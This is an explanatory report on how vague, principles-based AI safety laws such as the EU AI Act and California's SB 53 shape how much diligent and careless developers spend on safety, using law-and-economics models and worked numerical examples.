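# How vague, principles-based rules affect what diligent and careless firms spend on safety

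## Rules, principles and the AI laws in question

Governments that want firms to act safely can prescribe conduct in advance, as a speed limit does, or state a goal and leave each firm to work out how to reach it. Lawmakers drafting the first statutes on advanced AI have relied heavily on stated goals, largely because nobody yet knows in detail which precautions make a powerful AI system safe. A developer may therefore have a legal duty to keep serious risks down without knowing how much testing, security or delay will satisfy the authority that later judges its conduct. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about how a firm responds to this kind of uncertainty. It might spend more on safety to be sure of complying, hold back until the requirements are clearer, or spend on whatever an inspector is most likely to notice.

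### Before or after the firm acts

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and gives examples of a specific rule and a principle. The rule would require developers to evaluate their systems for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. The principle is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A firm can check whether it complied with the rule by comparing its testing with the protocol. Under the principle, it has to decide which hazards count, how unlikely a disaster must be, and whether another month of testing is worth a late release. Most real laws mix rules and principles, and the paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

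The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguished rules from principles by when their content is decided. (His "standard" is what writers on regulation now usually call a principle, not a technical standard, which is a detailed specification from a standards body.) Lawmakers decide what a specific rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides what a principle requires afterwards, when applying it to what a firm did. Someone has to make these decisions either way, so Kaplow asked when it is cheaper to make them in advance.

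As a simplification, suppose that a specific rule costs K more to write than a principle, that each of n firms pays an extra amount a for advice on what the principle means, and that each of m disputes costs an extra b to decide under the principle. The specific rule is cheaper overall when na + mb is greater than K. Speed limits easily meet this condition, because millions of drivers would otherwise have to work out a reasonable speed for themselves. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and a good rule would be very expensive to write while the science is unsettled, so principles are probably cheaper. Kaplow also saw that the choice affects conduct, because people who find legal advice expensive may go without it and act on a guess.

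Kaplow places the decisive moment after the firm acts, while Schuett and colleagues place it slightly earlier, when the firm interprets the principle and chooses what to do. Both moments matter here because the firm spends money according to its own reading of the principle, but a regulator or court later makes a second reading that prevails. This second reading sets the required level of care, which is the amount of care that the regulator or court decides the law demanded. Legal uncertainty is the firm's doubt about what that level will be.

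Enforcement uncertainty is doubt about whether a regulator will check a firm's work, pursue a breach or impose a penalty large enough to matter. A firm can face it even when it is fairly sure what the law demands. Enforcement uncertainty is easy to confuse with legal uncertainty because a vague statute and a badly staffed regulator together create a lot of both, but one can be high while the other is low. For example, a driver on an empty road at night may know the speed limit but not whether anyone is enforcing it.

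### What "principles-based" means

The wording of a law does not settle how officials will use it, as the legal scholar Julia Black argued in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008). Black was writing about Britain's financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, whose rulebook contained eleven broad Principles for Business. Such principles are general, set qualitative instead of numerical standards, and express the purpose behind them. Most govern behaviour, requiring a firm to act with integrity, for instance, or take reasonable care.

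Black distinguishes four forms of principles-based regulation. In the formal kind, the rulebook contains principles, but this does not determine how officials behave. In the substantive kind, officials and firms discuss what a requirement means, and firms work out much of how to apply it. The regulator looks at outcomes and internal management systems, and tends to negotiate before it punishes. A regulator can work this way with few principles in its rulebook. Black's example is the British Columbia Securities Commission, which adopted the approach although the principles-based statute written for it never came into force. Full principles-based regulation combines principles in the rulebook with these practices. The polycentric form adds outsiders who help settle what the principles mean, such as trade associations that write guidance or consultants who design a firm's compliance systems.

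These distinctions explain how a vague text can leave firms in little doubt. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, did not specify what proportion of its shares a company had to offer the public, but people who worked in that market knew that the exchange expected at least 10 per cent. Black concludes that certainty depends on whether the regulator, the firms and the tribunals share an understanding of the words. Precision helps up to a point, but a long and intricate rule creates gaps and contradictions. A shared understanding takes years of contact and decided cases to build, and AI regulators have barely started.

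### Two kinds of firm

An AI developer's safety investment is the money, staff and computing time it uses, and the delay it accepts, to make harm less likely or less severe. Delay counts because a late release can cost the developer more than the tests that delayed it.

Firms differ in how much care they would take without any law. Care is cheap for some, perhaps because they already employ the right engineers. Some expect to bear most of the harm they cause, through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged name. This report calls a firm in either position "diligent", because it tends to take more care. A "careless" firm finds care costly or expects others to bear much of the harm it causes, so it tends to take less. The labels describe only incentives, so a conscientious start-up with little money and nothing to lose in a lawsuit may face the incentives of a careless firm.

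Both diligent and careless firms can overcomply, taking more care than they expect the law to require, or undercomply, taking less. They can also comply minimally, meeting the parts of a duty that are easy to check and neglecting the rest. A single scale of more or less care doesn't capture this. Even if a developer spends heavily on a polished safety document, it is complying minimally if its tests are perfunctory.

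Schuett and colleagues compare principles with specific rules and note that principles can lead to over- or under-compliance, depending on firms' "risk profiles". They still recommend starting with principles for frontier AI, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge grows. They state several assumptions behind this advice, including that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. The second assumption is weaker than it looks, because a large company can survive uncertainty but might do so by spending either more or less on safety.

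### How vague the AI laws are

The European Union's AI Act sets a precise threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose AI models, but the duties themselves are imprecise. They apply to models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most powerful capabilities. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the capabilities or impact equivalent. Developers can count operations, so in most cases they know whether the strictest duties apply to their model.

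For general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes four main duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the market. The provider must evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

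Each phrase is vague in a different way. "Adequate" sets a level without a number. The duty to mitigate does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. The "state of the art" changes over time, partly because of diligent firms. When the best laboratories invent a better test, they may raise the required level of care for everyone, including themselves. The Act reduces this uncertainty somewhat by letting providers use codes of practice and technical standards to show compliance. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, so it again has to work out what "adequate" means.

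These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safety measures, restrict or recall a model, and seek fines. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. A provider can be fined only if it broke the law "intentionally or negligently", which is a second vague test in addition to the vague duties themselves. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

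It is much less clear how often the Commission will use these powers than what they are. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Even then, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, a provider can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without a penalty. In Black's terms, the EU combines a formal principle in Article 55 with a substantive style of supervision. That style probably lowers legal uncertainty for firms, since they can ask what officials want. It may also lower the expected cost of having done too little, because officials first respond to a shortfall by talking to the firm.

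Legislators decided that open wording could not yet work alone for the Act's separate duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament voted to postpone parts of the Act so that the necessary technical standards and support would be ready, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments are now in force and move many of the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They did not change the date for the duties on models with systemic risk.

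California mixes rules and principles differently. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must write and carry out protocols for managing catastrophic risk, according to Latham & Watkins's *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The statute lists topics that a protocol must cover, such as the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, but lets the developer decide how to address them. Each large developer therefore writes down its own level of care, whereas the EU requires an adequate result and can disagree with a developer about what is adequate.

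The procedural parts of the California law are far more specific. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and must review its protocol at least once a year. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat to life, whereas a European provider must interpret what "undue delay" means.

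California's attorney general enforces the statute through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and a large developer violates it by departing from its own published protocol. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single penalty is always less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Earlier proposals were tougher and in places more exact. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists a "kill switch" for certain AI and third-party audits among their provisions. Developers and their trade associations were divided over the bill. When a committee of the California Assembly analysed it, Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. This is thin evidence about spending, because publicly supporting a bill takes little effort,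 but it suggests that developers did not all expect the same burden.

Other US states have tried both techniques. Colorado's 2024 AI statute, as first passed, set out a broad principle that developers and users of high-risk systems must take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed its start date in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, New York was still considering a frontier AI bill when California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one in December 2025.

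The British approach relied almost entirely on principles. A government white paper of March 2023 set out five for every sector: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government gave them no statutory force and left existing regulators, such as those for medicines or competition, to apply them in their own fields. A firm that ignored the principles therefore broke the law only if it breached an older law that a regulator had begun to interpret using them.

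| | What is specific | What is open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumption at 10^25 operations; ceiling on fines | "State of the art" testing, "adequate" security, how far to mitigate | The provider first, then the Commission; the Court of Justice reviews fines |
| California SB 53 | Deadlines for incident reports; transparency report before release; yearly review | The content of the safety protocol and the risk it tolerates | The developer writes it; the attorney general enforces it |
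| UK principles of 2023 | Five headings | What each heading demands in a given case | Existing sector regulators |

### One duty, two firms

Black records two seemingly contradictory complaints about principles. Lawyers say principles are so unpredictable that firms become timid, while consumer advocates say principles let firms "backslide" to the least they can get away with. Both complaints could be right if they concern different firms.

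In a hypothetical case, two developers have models above the EU threshold, and each must provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Each believes that the AI Office, if it examined the matter, would require spending of between €20 million and €60 million a year, and neither can narrow the range. Without any law, the diligent firm would spend €45 million and the careless firm €10 million.

If the authorities enforced a specific rule in the middle of the range, at €40 million, the careless firm would quadruple its spending and the diligent firm would have no legal reason to change. Under the principle, it is harder to predict which firm would change its spending, and in which direction. The diligent firm might raise its spending towards €60 million to be safe, leave it unchanged, or gradually reduce it because nobody rewards the last few million. The careless firm might raise its spending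 to a level that a regulator would probably accept. It might also stay at €10 million and trust that no one will check, or add €3 million for the certificates and paperwork that an inspector looks at first.

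## How much care a firm takes when it does not know what the law requires

A firm that cannot tell whether the law requires €20 million or €60 million of safety spending still has to choose a figure. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) calculated the choice of a firm that only wants to minimize its expected costs. They found that vagueness can make the firm take too much care or too little, even if courts are as likely to demand too much as too little. Earlier writers had suggested that errors matter only when they are biased in one direction.

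### What one more euro of care is worth

A firm's care costs x euros, and H is the harm, in euros, that the firm can expect to cause other people. More care lowers H. The best level of care for society minimizes x + H. At that level, one more euro of care prevents one euro of expected harm.

The firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes and would as soon lose €1 million for certain as face a 10 per cent chance of losing €10 million. It chooses its care first. A court or regulator then settles the required level of care, and the firm pays for the harm only if its own care is below that level. The firm can't foresee the required level, but it has a view of how likely each possible level is. If q is the chance that the required level turns out to be above the firm's care, the firm's expected bill is

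x + q × H

Now suppose the firm already takes the best level of care and is considering one more euro. That euro would prevent a euro of harm, but the firm pays for harm only with probability q, so to the firm this is worth only q. The euro also makes liability slightly less likely. If it lowers the chance of liability by f, it saves the firm a further f × H, because the firm is less likely to have to pay for all the harm that remains. In total, the extra euro saves

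q + f × H

The firm spends the euro if this sum is more than 1, and cuts back if it is less than 1.

The q in this sum is familiar from the economics of crime, where a small chance of punishment deters less than a large one. If it were the only term, a vague law would always lead to too little care, because q is less than 1. Calfee and Craswell explain that earlier models of deterrence typically left out f × H, apparently because they assumed that the chance of punishment depended on how hard the authorities worked, not on how badly the offender behaved. Under a vague law, a firm can lower its chance of punishment by taking more care, which gives it a reason to build a safety margin.

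### Why the jump in liability matters

The safety margin is valuable only because liability jumps at the required level. Under *full damages*, a firm that falls just short of the requirement pays for all the harm it causes, while a firm that just meets it pays nothing. Calfee and Craswell give the example of a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. When a field burns, it may be impossible to know whether better equipment would have prevented the fire, so a court may make a careless railway pay for all the damage.

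Under *incremental damages*, the firm pays only for the difference between the harm at its actual level of care and the harm at the required level. Courts often use this rule when they know what harm a compliant firm would have caused. A tiny shortfall in care then costs the firm almost nothing, so it gains nothing by making one less likely. The term f × H disappears and the extra euro saves only q, so the firm can undercomply but never overcomply.

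These two rules are cases of a more general one, in which the penalty for a slight breach can be any size, and a larger penalty leads the firm to take more care. Fines under the EU AI Act don't fit either rule neatly, because their ceiling depends on turnover, not harm. But the Commission has to weigh the gravity of a breach, which suggests that small shortfalls will bring small fines, and that firms have little reason to take more care than they think the law requires.

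### A worked example

Let expected harm be 1/x, so that doubling care halves the harm. The best level of care is then 1, where care and expected harm each cost 1. The firm believes that the required level follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 1, so a strict surprise is as likely as a lenient one. The standard deviation, σ, measures how vague the law is. At σ = 0.3, the firm thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the required level is between 0.7 and 1.3. Under full damages, it chooses x to minimise

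P(required level > x) × 1/x + x

| Vagueness (σ) | Care under full damages | Chance of liability under full damages | Expected bill under full damages | Care under incremental damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 23% | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 52% | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 53% | 1.46 | 0.73 |

At σ = 0.3 under full damages, raising care from 1.00 to 1.22 costs the firm 0.22. It cuts the chance of liability from 50 to 23 per cent and expected damages from 0.50 to 0.19, which more than covers the cost. At σ = 3, raising care from 0.80 to 1.00 would lower the chance of liability only from 53 to 50 per cent. It would cost 0.20 and save 0.16 in expected damages.

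The sum q + f × H gives the same result. At the best level of care, q is 0.5, H is 1 and f is about 0.4/σ, so the firm overcomplies if 0.5 + 0.4/σ is more than 1, which means σ is below about 0.8. If σ were about 0.8, the rule's vagueness would not distort the firm's choice, but a regulator could hardly aim for this without knowing how unsure the firm is.

Care is low at σ = 3 partly because of the bell curve. A curve that wide puts a 37 per cent probability on required levels below zero, which can only mean that the law demands nothing. The firm is therefore responding largely to a good chance of owing nothing whatever it does. If the possible requirements start well above zero, the firm may instead spend too much. For example, if one unit stands for €40 million and the firm thinks every figure from €20 million to €60 million is equally likely, it spends about €49 million under full damages,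 or €9 million more than the best level.

### Penalties and requirements that might correct the firm's choice

When offenders often escape punishment, economists' standard remedy is to multiply the penalty by 1/q, where q is the chance of punishment. An offender who escapes half the time would then pay double when caught. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, and Calfee and Craswell show that it works under incremental damages. Under that rule, an extra euro spent on care saves the firm q euros in expected damages, and multiplying damages by 1/q raises the saving to exactly one euro.

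Under full damages, the usual remedy of multiplying damages by 1/q, where q is the chance of liability, raises care too far because it also multiplies f × H. The correct multiplier is 1/(q + f × H), which is always less than 1/q. If the firm already overcomplies, the correct multiplier is less than 1, so the court should reduce damages. In the example, a firm taking the best level of care has an even chance of liability, so the usual remedy would double damages. At σ = 0.3, doubling them raises care from 1.22 to 1.37, while multiplying them by 0.55 gives the best level. The correct multiplier is 1.11 at σ = 1 and 1.58 at σ = 3.

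By the same arithmetic, weak enforcement easily removes overcompliance. If the authority pursues only some shortfalls, the reduction in expected damages from extra care shrinks in proportion to the share pursued. At σ = 0.3 and with ordinary full damages, the firm overcomplies only if it expects the authority to pursue more than about 55 per cent of shortfalls. An authority that starts with dialogue, as the EU's AI Office does, may well pursue fewer.

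A regulator could instead announce a stricter requirement. In the example at σ = 1, moving the centre of the firm's beliefs from 1 to 1.2 raises its care only from 0.95 to 0.98. To get care of 1, the regulator would have to aim for about 1.3. Calfee and Craswell prove that under incremental damages the firm's care moves in the same direction as the requirement, but by less. This is normally true under full damages too, but a firm already well short of the requirement may respond to a stricter one by taking less care, because extra care now does much less to protect it from liability.

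One remedy works however vague the law is. The court would charge a firm that fell short of the required level for the extra harm this caused, and pay a firm that exceeded it for the harm it avoided. Each extra euro spent on care would then save or earn the firm the full value of the harm it prevented, whether the firm turned out to be above or below the required level. Calfee and Craswell suggest that legal systems don't do this partly because every firm would have to come to court to pay or collect. Under ordinary law, a firm that exceeds the required level gains only protection in case the level turns out to be higher than it expected.

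### Testing the theory in a laboratory

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested how people respond when a legal threshold becomes less predictable. Participants used a slider to choose how much of an activity to undertake, and saw the payoff for each position in numbers and graphs. Hoeppner and Lyhs set the threshold and varied how unpredictable it was.

When the threshold varied a little, participants overcomplied, choosing less of the activity than was best. As it varied more, they chose too much. This matches the pattern in the full-damages column of the table.

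In the experiment, compliant choices became steadily rarer as variability increased, and even the smallest amount of variability made individuals' choices erratic. The theory doesn't predict these erratic choices, because in its model identical firms with the same doubts all choose the same level of care. If real firms' choices vary as the participants' did, the average level of care could look acceptable while some firms fall far short of it.

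It is hard to know how far this carries over to companies. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that a slider with displayed payoffs could represent any kind of uncertainty, including doubt about getting caught. Participants could also see payoffs that an AI developer would have to guess. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to these incentives when they can see them than that firms estimate them correctly. It has also had little follow-up, and Hoeppner (2021), in *List of Publications & Research Projects*, still listed it as a working paper five years later.

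Vague instructions can also reduce effort simply because people don't know what good work looks like. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, gave people documents to edit and let them do more than the instructions required. People given specific instructions did better work than those given vague ones, even when they went beyond what was required. Boussalis and colleagues link this result to tasks where people need guidance. Safety testing of AI models is probably such a task for a new developer, but less so for the laboratories that invent the tests.

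### When vagueness costs a firm money

Vagueness can reduce a firm's profits even if it barely changes the firm's care. Baker and Raskolnikov show this for *targeted enforcement*, in which the authority is more likely to act the further a firm falls below the required level. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, a securities regulator is more likely to pursue a firm for overstating its earnings by 30 per cent than by 10 per cent, although both break the law. Regulators with few staff have good reason to work this way, since flagrant cases are easier to prove.

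Suppose a firm's level of care is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each point below the required level adds one percentage point to its chance of a penalty. If the required level is certain to be 50, the firm faces no penalty. If the level is equally likely to be 40 or 60, the firm is 10 points short half the time, so its chance of a penalty is 5 per cent. If the level is equally likely to be 20 or 80, the chance is 15 per cent. The average required level is 50 in every case, but the chance of a penalty rises with vagueness because the firm gains nothing when the level turns out to be lenient.

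The firm can adjust its care, but this recovers little of the loss, because it had already chosen the level that minimized its costs, and small changes near that level barely affect the total. Penalties that increase with the size of the shortfall have the same effect as targeting, even if the authority pursues every breach. Without either, vagueness can raise or lower the firm's costs. In the worked example, the firm's expected bill under full damages rises from 1.00 to 1.50 as the law becomes vaguer, then falls slightly.

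Targeting also removes the jump in liability that led to overcompliance in Calfee and Craswell's model. A firm that narrowly misses the required level is unlikely to face any penalty, so a safety margin is worth less to it. If the expected penalty for each unit of shortfall only equals the harm it causes, the firm undercomplies, just as it does under incremental damages. When a regulator reserves its powers for the worst cases, vague rules may therefore cost firms money without making them take more care.

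Uncertainty about the inspection rate or the size of the penalty does not harm a risk-neutral firm, as long as the average stays the same. If the inspection rate is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, the firm's expected penalty is the same as if the rate were certain to be 20 per cent. Baker and Raskolnikov conclude that a government that wants firms to be uncertain should make them uncertain about inspections or penalties, not about what the law requires.

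A precise rule can still leave a firm exposed if the authority measures its conduct badly. Baker and Raskolnikov give the example of a livestock farm whose permit sets an exact limit for a chemical in the soil, but whose inspector takes unreliable soil samples. Larger measurement errors hurt the farm in the same way a vaguer law would. A rule requiring an AI model to pass a named test would have the same problem if the test gave inconsistent results.

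Baker and Raskolnikov's evidence that firms dislike vagueness comes from a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions. Three-quarters of the businesses said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. This is consistent with the model, but managers who simply dislike risk could give the same answer, and respondents did not have to commit to paying more.

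The effect reverses when a firm needs permission from a cautious regulator, one that tends to refuse borderline cases. Suppose the regulator refuses any plan below the required level of care, and each point above that level adds one percentage point to the chance of approval. A plan that offers care of 50 has a 5 per cent chance if the level is equally likely to be 40 or 60, and a 15 per cent chance if it is equally likely to be 20 or 80. The wider range helps the firm because its plan is more likely to be approved at a level of 20 than at 40, and would be refused at either 60 or 80.

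Baker and Raskolnikov base their claim that regulators are this cautious mainly on conversations with lawyers and former officials. In any case, neither the EU's duties on models with systemic risk nor California's frontier AI statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Developers under these laws are closer to the case of targeted enforcement, which gives them a financial reason to want clearer duties.

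### What the models leave out

In these models, a firm chooses only how much care to take, and every extra euro it spends reduces harm. Real firms can also spend money on protecting themselves without making anyone safer. The doctoral thesis *Defensive behavior in principal-agent relationships* defines defensive behavior as decisions that serve a client less well but make the decision-maker more likely to meet a vague requirement. In its experiments, this behavior was very sensitive to vagueness, and reducing legal uncertainty or liability did not always reduce it. Some of the overcompliance at σ = 0.3 might therefore consist of legal opinions and paperwork.

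The models also assume that the firm knows the odds of being held liable. An AI developer has almost no decided cases from which to estimate them, and people often dislike unknown odds. *Vague Auditing Standards and Ambiguity Aversion* (2012) applies this to auditors whose liability depends on a vague duty of care. Pessimism about unknown odds strengthens an auditor's incentive to avoid the worst outcome, but a tendency to pay little attention to differences in likelihood weakens that incentive. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm adds a safety margin because extra care makes liability less likely, so a firm that doesn't notice this effect would have less reason to add one.

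Calfee and Craswell show that a risk-averse firm, which would pay extra to avoid a gamble, takes more care under full damages than a risk-neutral one. Baker and Raskolnikov accept that companies can behave this way, for example because managers fear for their jobs or because a large fine could bankrupt the firm.

These models also leave out the reactions of the people who impose penalties, whose willingness to impose a fine may depend on its size. In the experiment in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), some participants could steal money intended for charity, and others acted as judges. The money sometimes disappeared by chance, so judges could not be sure that missing money had been stolen. Higher fines made judges less willing to punish, and violations increased with uncertainty. A legislature that raises penalties to make up for rare enforcement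 could therefore make enforcement even rarer.

In the models, the required level of care doesn't depend on what firms do, whereas the EU's "state of the art" changes when a leading laboratory improves its tests. Penalties in the models also arrive promptly, but financial firms have sometimes learned only years later what a principle required of them. Calfee and Craswell assume that all firms have the same costs of care and cause the same harm, so in their model a vague rule changes every firm's level of care in the same direction.

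## Why the same vague rule moves diligent and careless firms apart

*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) changes the standard model to let the cost of care differ between firms. In this version, when a requirement is vague, firms with low costs tend to do more than the law requires and firms with high costs tend to do less. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci see this as an argument for vague law, because a regulator who cannot observe each firm's costs would want much the same result. The argument is weaker when a firm takes little care because it does not expect to pay for the harm it causes.

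### A known requirement brings firms to the same point

In the worked example, expected harm is 1/x and a unit of care costs 1. If a unit instead costs a diligent firm 0.5 and a careless firm 2, the best level of care for society is 1.41 for the diligent firm and 0.71 for the careless one.

A regulator that cannot see these costs has to set one requirement for all firms. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci assume that it picks the level that would be best for a firm with average costs, which is 1 in the example. If both firms know the requirement, both choose 1.00. The diligent firm stops there because it owes nothing once it complies, although further care would prevent more harm than it costs. The careless firm complies because that costs it 2.00, while the cheapest way of breaking the rule (choosing a care level of 0.71 and paying for all the harm) would cost 2.83.

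Only a firm whose care costs more than four times the average would rather break the rule. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's illustrative population, where a few firms have very high costs and most have moderate ones, more than 95 per cent of firms choose exactly the required level of care.

### A vague requirement spreads them out

A firm adds care until another unit would cost at least as much as it saves in expected liability. When the requirement is known, that saving drops to zero once the firm meets it, so firms with very different costs of care stop at the same level. When the requirement is vague, the saving shrinks gradually, so each firm's level of care depends on its own costs. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this the *smoothing channel*.

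In the table, as before, both firms expect a requirement centred on 1 with standard deviation σ, and a firm that falls below the requirement pays for all the harm. The last column is the sum of both firms' care costs and expected harm.

| Vagueness (σ) | Diligent firm's care | Careless firm's care | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 4.56 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 4.37 |
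| 1 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 4.35 |
| Best for society | 1.41 | 0.71 | 4.24 |

A little vagueness makes both firms add a safety margin. The margin is useful in the diligent firm but wasteful in the careless one, and total cost rises slightly. By σ = 0.3, the careless firm has dropped below the requirement while the diligent firm has moved further above it. At σ = 1, both firms are close to their own best levels, and total cost is close to its minimum. Above σ = 1, the chance of escaping liability weakens both firms' incentives, and total cost rises again.

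Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci find the same pattern in a large population of firms. As uncertainty grows, the total cost of accidents first rises, then falls nearly to its ideal level, and finally rises above its starting point.

In the example, a firm does more than the law is expected to require if a unit of care costs it less than 0.5 + 0.4/σ. This limit is about 1.83 at σ = 0.3, so even a firm with costs well above average overcomplies. It falls to 0.90 at σ = 1 and 0.63 at σ = 3, so the vaguer the law, the cheaper care must be for a firm to overcomply.

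Vagueness does not help a firm with average costs, because the known requirement already matched its best level of care. Any vagueness moves the firm away from that level, for example to 1.22 at σ = 0.3. In the published version of their paper, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026) conclude that uncertainty worsens the incentives of firms with middling costs and improves those of firms nearer the extremes, so the overall effect depends on the mix of firms. In an industry of similar firms, vagueness would only worsen incentives. For frontier AI, the case for vague duties therefore depends partly on how much developers' costs of care differ.

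The benefit for diligent firms also depends on the penalty. Under incremental damages, every firm takes less care than is best for society if the requirement is vague. In the example, the diligent firm's care stays at 1.00 however vague the requirement becomes. The careless firm's care would be 0.71 if the requirement were known, and falls to 0.66 at σ = 0.3 and 0.58 at σ = 1. The firms still move apart, but only because the careless one takes less care. Fines under the EU AI Act will probably grow with the shortfall, so this may be the more realistic case for AI developers.

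### Guessing the requirement from one's own costs

In the smoothing channel, all firms have the same beliefs about the law. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's other mechanism, the *projection channel*, their beliefs differ. A developer may understand that it has to take "reasonable" care, meaning the care that would be best for an average developer, without knowing what care costs the average developer. It knows its own costs best, so it reasons from those. A developer that finds testing cheap will infer that testing is probably cheap for others too, and that the law therefore probably requires a lot of it, while one that finds testing expensive will infer that the law requires less.

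This need not be a mistake. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells a firm to treat itself as a sample of one. The weight that it should put on its own costs is

V / (V + S)

where V is the variance of its initial belief about average costs and S is the variance of costs between firms (both measured on a logarithmic scale). A firm that knows little about its industry has a high V and relies mostly on its own case.

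If V and S both equal 1, the weight is one half. Under Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's formulas, a firm whose care costs half the average then expects a requirement of about 1.12, and a firm whose care costs twice the average expects about 0.79, although the true requirement is 1.00 for both. The first firm chooses care of about 1.41 and the second about 0.84. In this version of the model, greater initial doubt keeps lowering the total cost of accidents until that cost is close to the ideal, because firms with more doubt rely more on their own costs, which are a good guide to what they ought to do.

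The mechanism works only while firms are wrong about the law. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci accept that experience may correct these mistakes, but they think most people remain ignorant of most laws that apply to them. Projection can also make a firm underestimate its chance of a penalty. If a law penalises "abnormally dangerous" activities, a firm that is used to danger may think its own level is normal. A manager with a self-serving bias, who confuses what is lawful with what is convenient, may think the law requires little care, regardless of what care costs the firm.

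### Careless because it will not pay

A firm can also have ordinary costs and be careless because it expects others to bear part of the harm. Suppose a unit of care costs it 1, but it expects to pay only half of any liability. Its expected bill is

½ × P(required level > x) × 1/x + x

Doubling the whole expression does not change which level of care is cheapest, and it gives

P(required level > x) × 1/x + 2x

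Halving the liability a firm expects to pay has the same effect on its choice of care as doubling the cost of care. A firm that expects to pay half and whose care costs 1 therefore chooses the same care, at every level of vagueness, as a firm that expects to pay in full and whose care costs 2. The next table compares two firms whose care costs 1, one that expects to pay for all the harm it is liable for and one that expects to pay for half.

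| Vagueness (σ) | Pays in full: care | Pays in full: expected bill | Pays half: care | Pays half: expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.46 | 0.56 | 1.06 |

When the requirement is known, the two firms take the same care and pay the same. At σ = 1, the firm that can escape half its liability takes about 30 per cent less care than the other and pays about a quarter less, which gives it an advantage if the two compete.

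A firm's low care of 0.66 can benefit or harm society, depending on its cause. If care costs the firm 2, moving from 1.00 to 0.66 reduces the total cost of care and harm by 0.17, because the known requirement was too strict for that firm. If care costs the firm 1 but it bears only half the harm it causes, the same move raises the total by 0.17. A regulator who sees only how much care a firm takes cannot tell whether vagueness has relieved it of an excessive burden or helped it shift costs onto the public. The projection channel does not explain the second firm's behaviour, since its own costs are average and would lead it to expect an average requirement.

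Shavell (1986) writes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with $30,000 in assets treats liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage and spend too little on its safety.

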